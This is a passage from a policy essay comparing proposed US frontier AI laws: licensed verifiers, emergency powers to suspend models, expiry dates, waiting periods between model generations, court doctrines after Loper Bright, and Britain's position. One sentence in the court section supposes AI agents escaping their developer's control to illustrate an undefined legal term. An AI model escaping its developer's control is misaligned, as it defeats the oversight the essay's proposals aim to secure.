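The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. If a new ability invalidated its last favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that.

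This mainly shortens the detection delay, because someone other than the developer would be looking continuously. It also keeps the tests current without new legislation. To get a licence, a verifier would need a plan for keeping its methods up to date, and it would lose the licence if they became obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for relying on licensed specialists instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will keep up better than fixed rules.

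Verifiers could come to serve the companies that pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks this would happen under Anthropic's draft bill, in which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence. He predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. But he credits the draft with giving evaluators a continuing role and better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does, according to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

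Good experimental evidence for this fear comes from a different industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

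The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would cover conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose its verifier. The act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A negligent verifier could lose its licence but wouldn't have to compensate anyone. ARI's blueprint is closer to the Gujarat experiment. Fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The government would do all the examining at first, because no healthy market in verification exists yet. If such a market develops, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each kind of risk, one of them assigned by the government.

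### Emergency power to restrict a model

An emergency power can cut the legislative delay to days, though only for one developer's models at a time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after making a preliminary determination that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

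The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and the act defines an imminent one as "present or impending." On a literal reading, the chance has to exist now, but the disaster can be years away. A judge might well read the phrase more narrowly.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He thinks the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law, partly because it would prevent states from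 suspending them.

Anthropic has reason to distrust an executive branch with wide discretion. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In June, export controls forced it to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks (The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). ARI, which wants more regulation, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. A president could use a vague emergency power to punish a company that criticised him, or threaten to use it and never have to justify it in court.

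The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. A company could therefore have a model restricted for 45 days before getting an ordinary hearing in court. That is slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, which Amodei called "very substantial" in this industry.

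Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill by comparing it with how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He accepted that the bar for using the power mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that even in workplace safety a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions on state law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). According to Punchbowl's sources, the company also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions under a separate Senate bill (Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar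 (D) were close*).

ARI's version is probably the best compromise, because it protects the public immediately and gives the company court review within days. A named senior official could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period.

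No version of the power helps if officials don't know about the danger, or if people have already copied the model's files.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It doesn't speed up the first law, but it can shorten the delay in revising an outdated one, because opponents of revision can no longer keep the old law by doing nothing. ARI's whole system would end after nine years unless Congress reauthorised it, with reviews beforehand. Nine years is a long time in AI development, since METR's time horizon would double 15 times before the vote even if it doubled only every seven months.

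Expiry dates often disappoint. Legislators may win over doubters by promising a later review, then renew the law with little scrutiny. A useful law can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed because one senator blocked a quick renewal, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 1. For frontier AI, a short expiry date makes most sense for the parts of a law that restrict others, such as a block on state rules. States can act again once such a block lapses, but nobody has to perform safety duties that have lapsed.

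### Waiting periods between models

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety research is exempt.

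A waiting period lengthens H in the earlier condition, D + L < H. It gives people time to study a model before it accelerates anything, and gives legislators time to react to what those people find.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He asks readers to suppose that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, which is long enough for California to pass another law like SB 53 and bring it into force. The real gain would be smaller, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

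The wait has other weaknesses. It wouldn't delay a model's release, so a criminal could use the new model while the developer's own researchers couldn't. Someone would also have to decide which models are strong enough to trigger it, and a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Safety and capabilities work overlap, so inspectors would have trouble telling whether a company was complying. The wait would bind only companies that the law can reach. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addresses how to align the regulator.

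### The proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft bill | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety standards | Under Secretary writes them within 180 days and reviews them yearly | None set by an agency | Regulator updates them on a fixed cycle and can't lower the level of safety |
| Changing who is covered | Thresholds can only rise | None reported | Regulator adjusts the computing threshold |
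| Capability triggers | Developer chooses them, subject to federal minimum requirements | Evaluator reports an imminent danger | Developer's framework states them, and the regulator judges whether they are adequate |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Registered evaluators that certify themselves | Government examiners, with accredited verifiers later |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior federal official, then a court |
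| Expiry date | None | None reported | Nine years |
| Wait between models | None | None; Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days separately | None |
| Stronger state laws | Blocked on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Blocked in similar areas, and states can't suspend models | Allowed |

Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than what other leading developers had offered. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on agency rules and emergency shutdowns, but thought someone who took safety seriously might still weaken those two powers if they didn't trust the executive branch.

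### A dangerous test result on a Monday

On Monday 1 March 2027, the safety team at Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier, finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Larkfield plans to release the model on 15 March. Suppose the company is now large enough for every rule to cover it, each proposal is fully in force, and any outside verifier hears of the result and reaches a conclusion by Friday 5 March.

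| | Who must be told | Who may act, and on what standard | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | Nobody because of the test alone; the public gets a summary of the risk assessment at release | Attorney general can sue if Larkfield breaks its framework or misleads the public | No power to block the release as dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifier tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary, on a preliminary determination of that risk | Monday 8 March, or earlier if the verifier is quick |
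| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Judge, on an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | After 8 March, whenever the judge rules |
| ARI's blueprint | Larkfield tells the government at the point its framework specifies | Senior official, then a court, on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Possibly Tuesday 2 March |

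Under SB 53, Larkfield's summary of risks from internal use might reach the state at the end of March, after the release. It might not mention the virus result, because the danger comes mainly from customers rather than from Larkfield's own use of the model. The company must follow its framework, so the attorney general can sue after a release if Larkfield committed there to holding back a model like this one. Without such a commitment, the release is lawful.

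Under the FRONTIER Act, an order served on 8 March would lapse by 22 April unless the Secretary made it final. Larkfield could ask for a hearing by 18 March. If the verifier decided that the danger wasn't imminent but that its last favourable report no longer held, it would have until 12 March, three days before the release, to tell the Under Secretary.

The timing under Anthropic's draft is hardest to predict. Neither Hashim nor Baker Botts mentions a deadline for the judge's decision, so the release could come before the decision unless the judge granted a temporary order. ARI's order could come fastest, but the government would have to go to court by Friday 5 March to keep it in force. The government might not need an order, since Larkfield would have to state in advance, in its framework, when it must stop. Amodei's waiting period would only keep the model out of research on its successor.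 If the wait began on Monday 1 March, it would end between 30 April and 30 May.

The example shows a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't count a dangerous test result as a critical safety incident. Larkfield therefore has no duty to report the result promptly, and the timetable depends on the verifier finding out. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence. Ball's 2025 draft statute counted it as a reportable incident when a model first crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds.

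### What American courts allow

Any federal law that relies on an agency has to withstand challenges in court. For forty years, under a practice known as Chevron deference, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

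The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". Suppose the Under Secretary decided that agents posting on an abandoned wiki had escaped their developer's control, and fined the developer for not reporting it. Before 2024 the government could have won by showing that its reading of the term was reasonable, but now it would have to persuade the judge that its reading was the best one. This uncertainty encourages companies to sue, and a lawsuit can hold up a rule for years.

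Congress can reduce the problem by delegating explicitly. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that a statute may give an agency discretion, in which case judges check only that the agency stays within it and reasons properly. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks is an explicit delegation. *Loper Bright* also concerned the meaning of laws, not scientific judgment. Under the act, a court could overturn a final emergency order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the Secretary's technical findings would still carry weight, whereas they would carry none under Anthropic's draft.

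Two other doctrines limit delegation. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so it probably couldn't stretch an old consumer protection law into a licensing system for frontier models. Congress must also give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is easy to do. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute for lacking one in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A duty to keep catastrophic risk below a model's benefits would very likely meet that requirement.

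Courts are more suspicious of private bodies that exercise public power. In the 2025 case, the Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the government agency kept the final say. Similarly, under both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, verifiers would report and recommend, but only the government could impose an order or a penalty.

### Agencies without staff

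An agency needs enough staff to meet the deadlines a statute sets. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write three sets of rules, after which it would have to license verifiers, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The July text would let the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so the rest of its budget would depend on Congress. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and wants examiners to supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

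Delegation would lose much of its speed advantage if the office that licenses verifiers were understaffed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has a year to hire a verifier after the office licenses the first suitable one. Even if the office did so on the day its rules were due, a developer could wait about 18 months after the act passed to hire one. If the office were a year late, the wait could be two and a half years.

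### The British comparison

Britain faces fewer legal obstacles. Its courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, and ministers routinely fill in the details of a short Act through regulations called statutory instruments. Parliament can usually only accept or reject these, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. A government with a majority can also pass the Act itself quickly. The Coronavirus Act 2020 became law six days after its introduction.

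This makes a narrow AI bill attractive. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A short Act could impose testing duties on those companies and let ministers or a regulator update the thresholds and methods. Critics of such "skeleton" laws, including a House of Lords committee in a 2021 report, object that they move important decisions out of Parliament. Delegation can also be slow. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its first main duties on illegal content didn't apply until March 2025 because the regulator had to consult on the detailed codes.

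As of early December 2026, Britain has no frontier AI statute. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham plans to seek an agreement on human control of AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain could probably legislate faster than the United States, but only once its government decides to introduce a bill.
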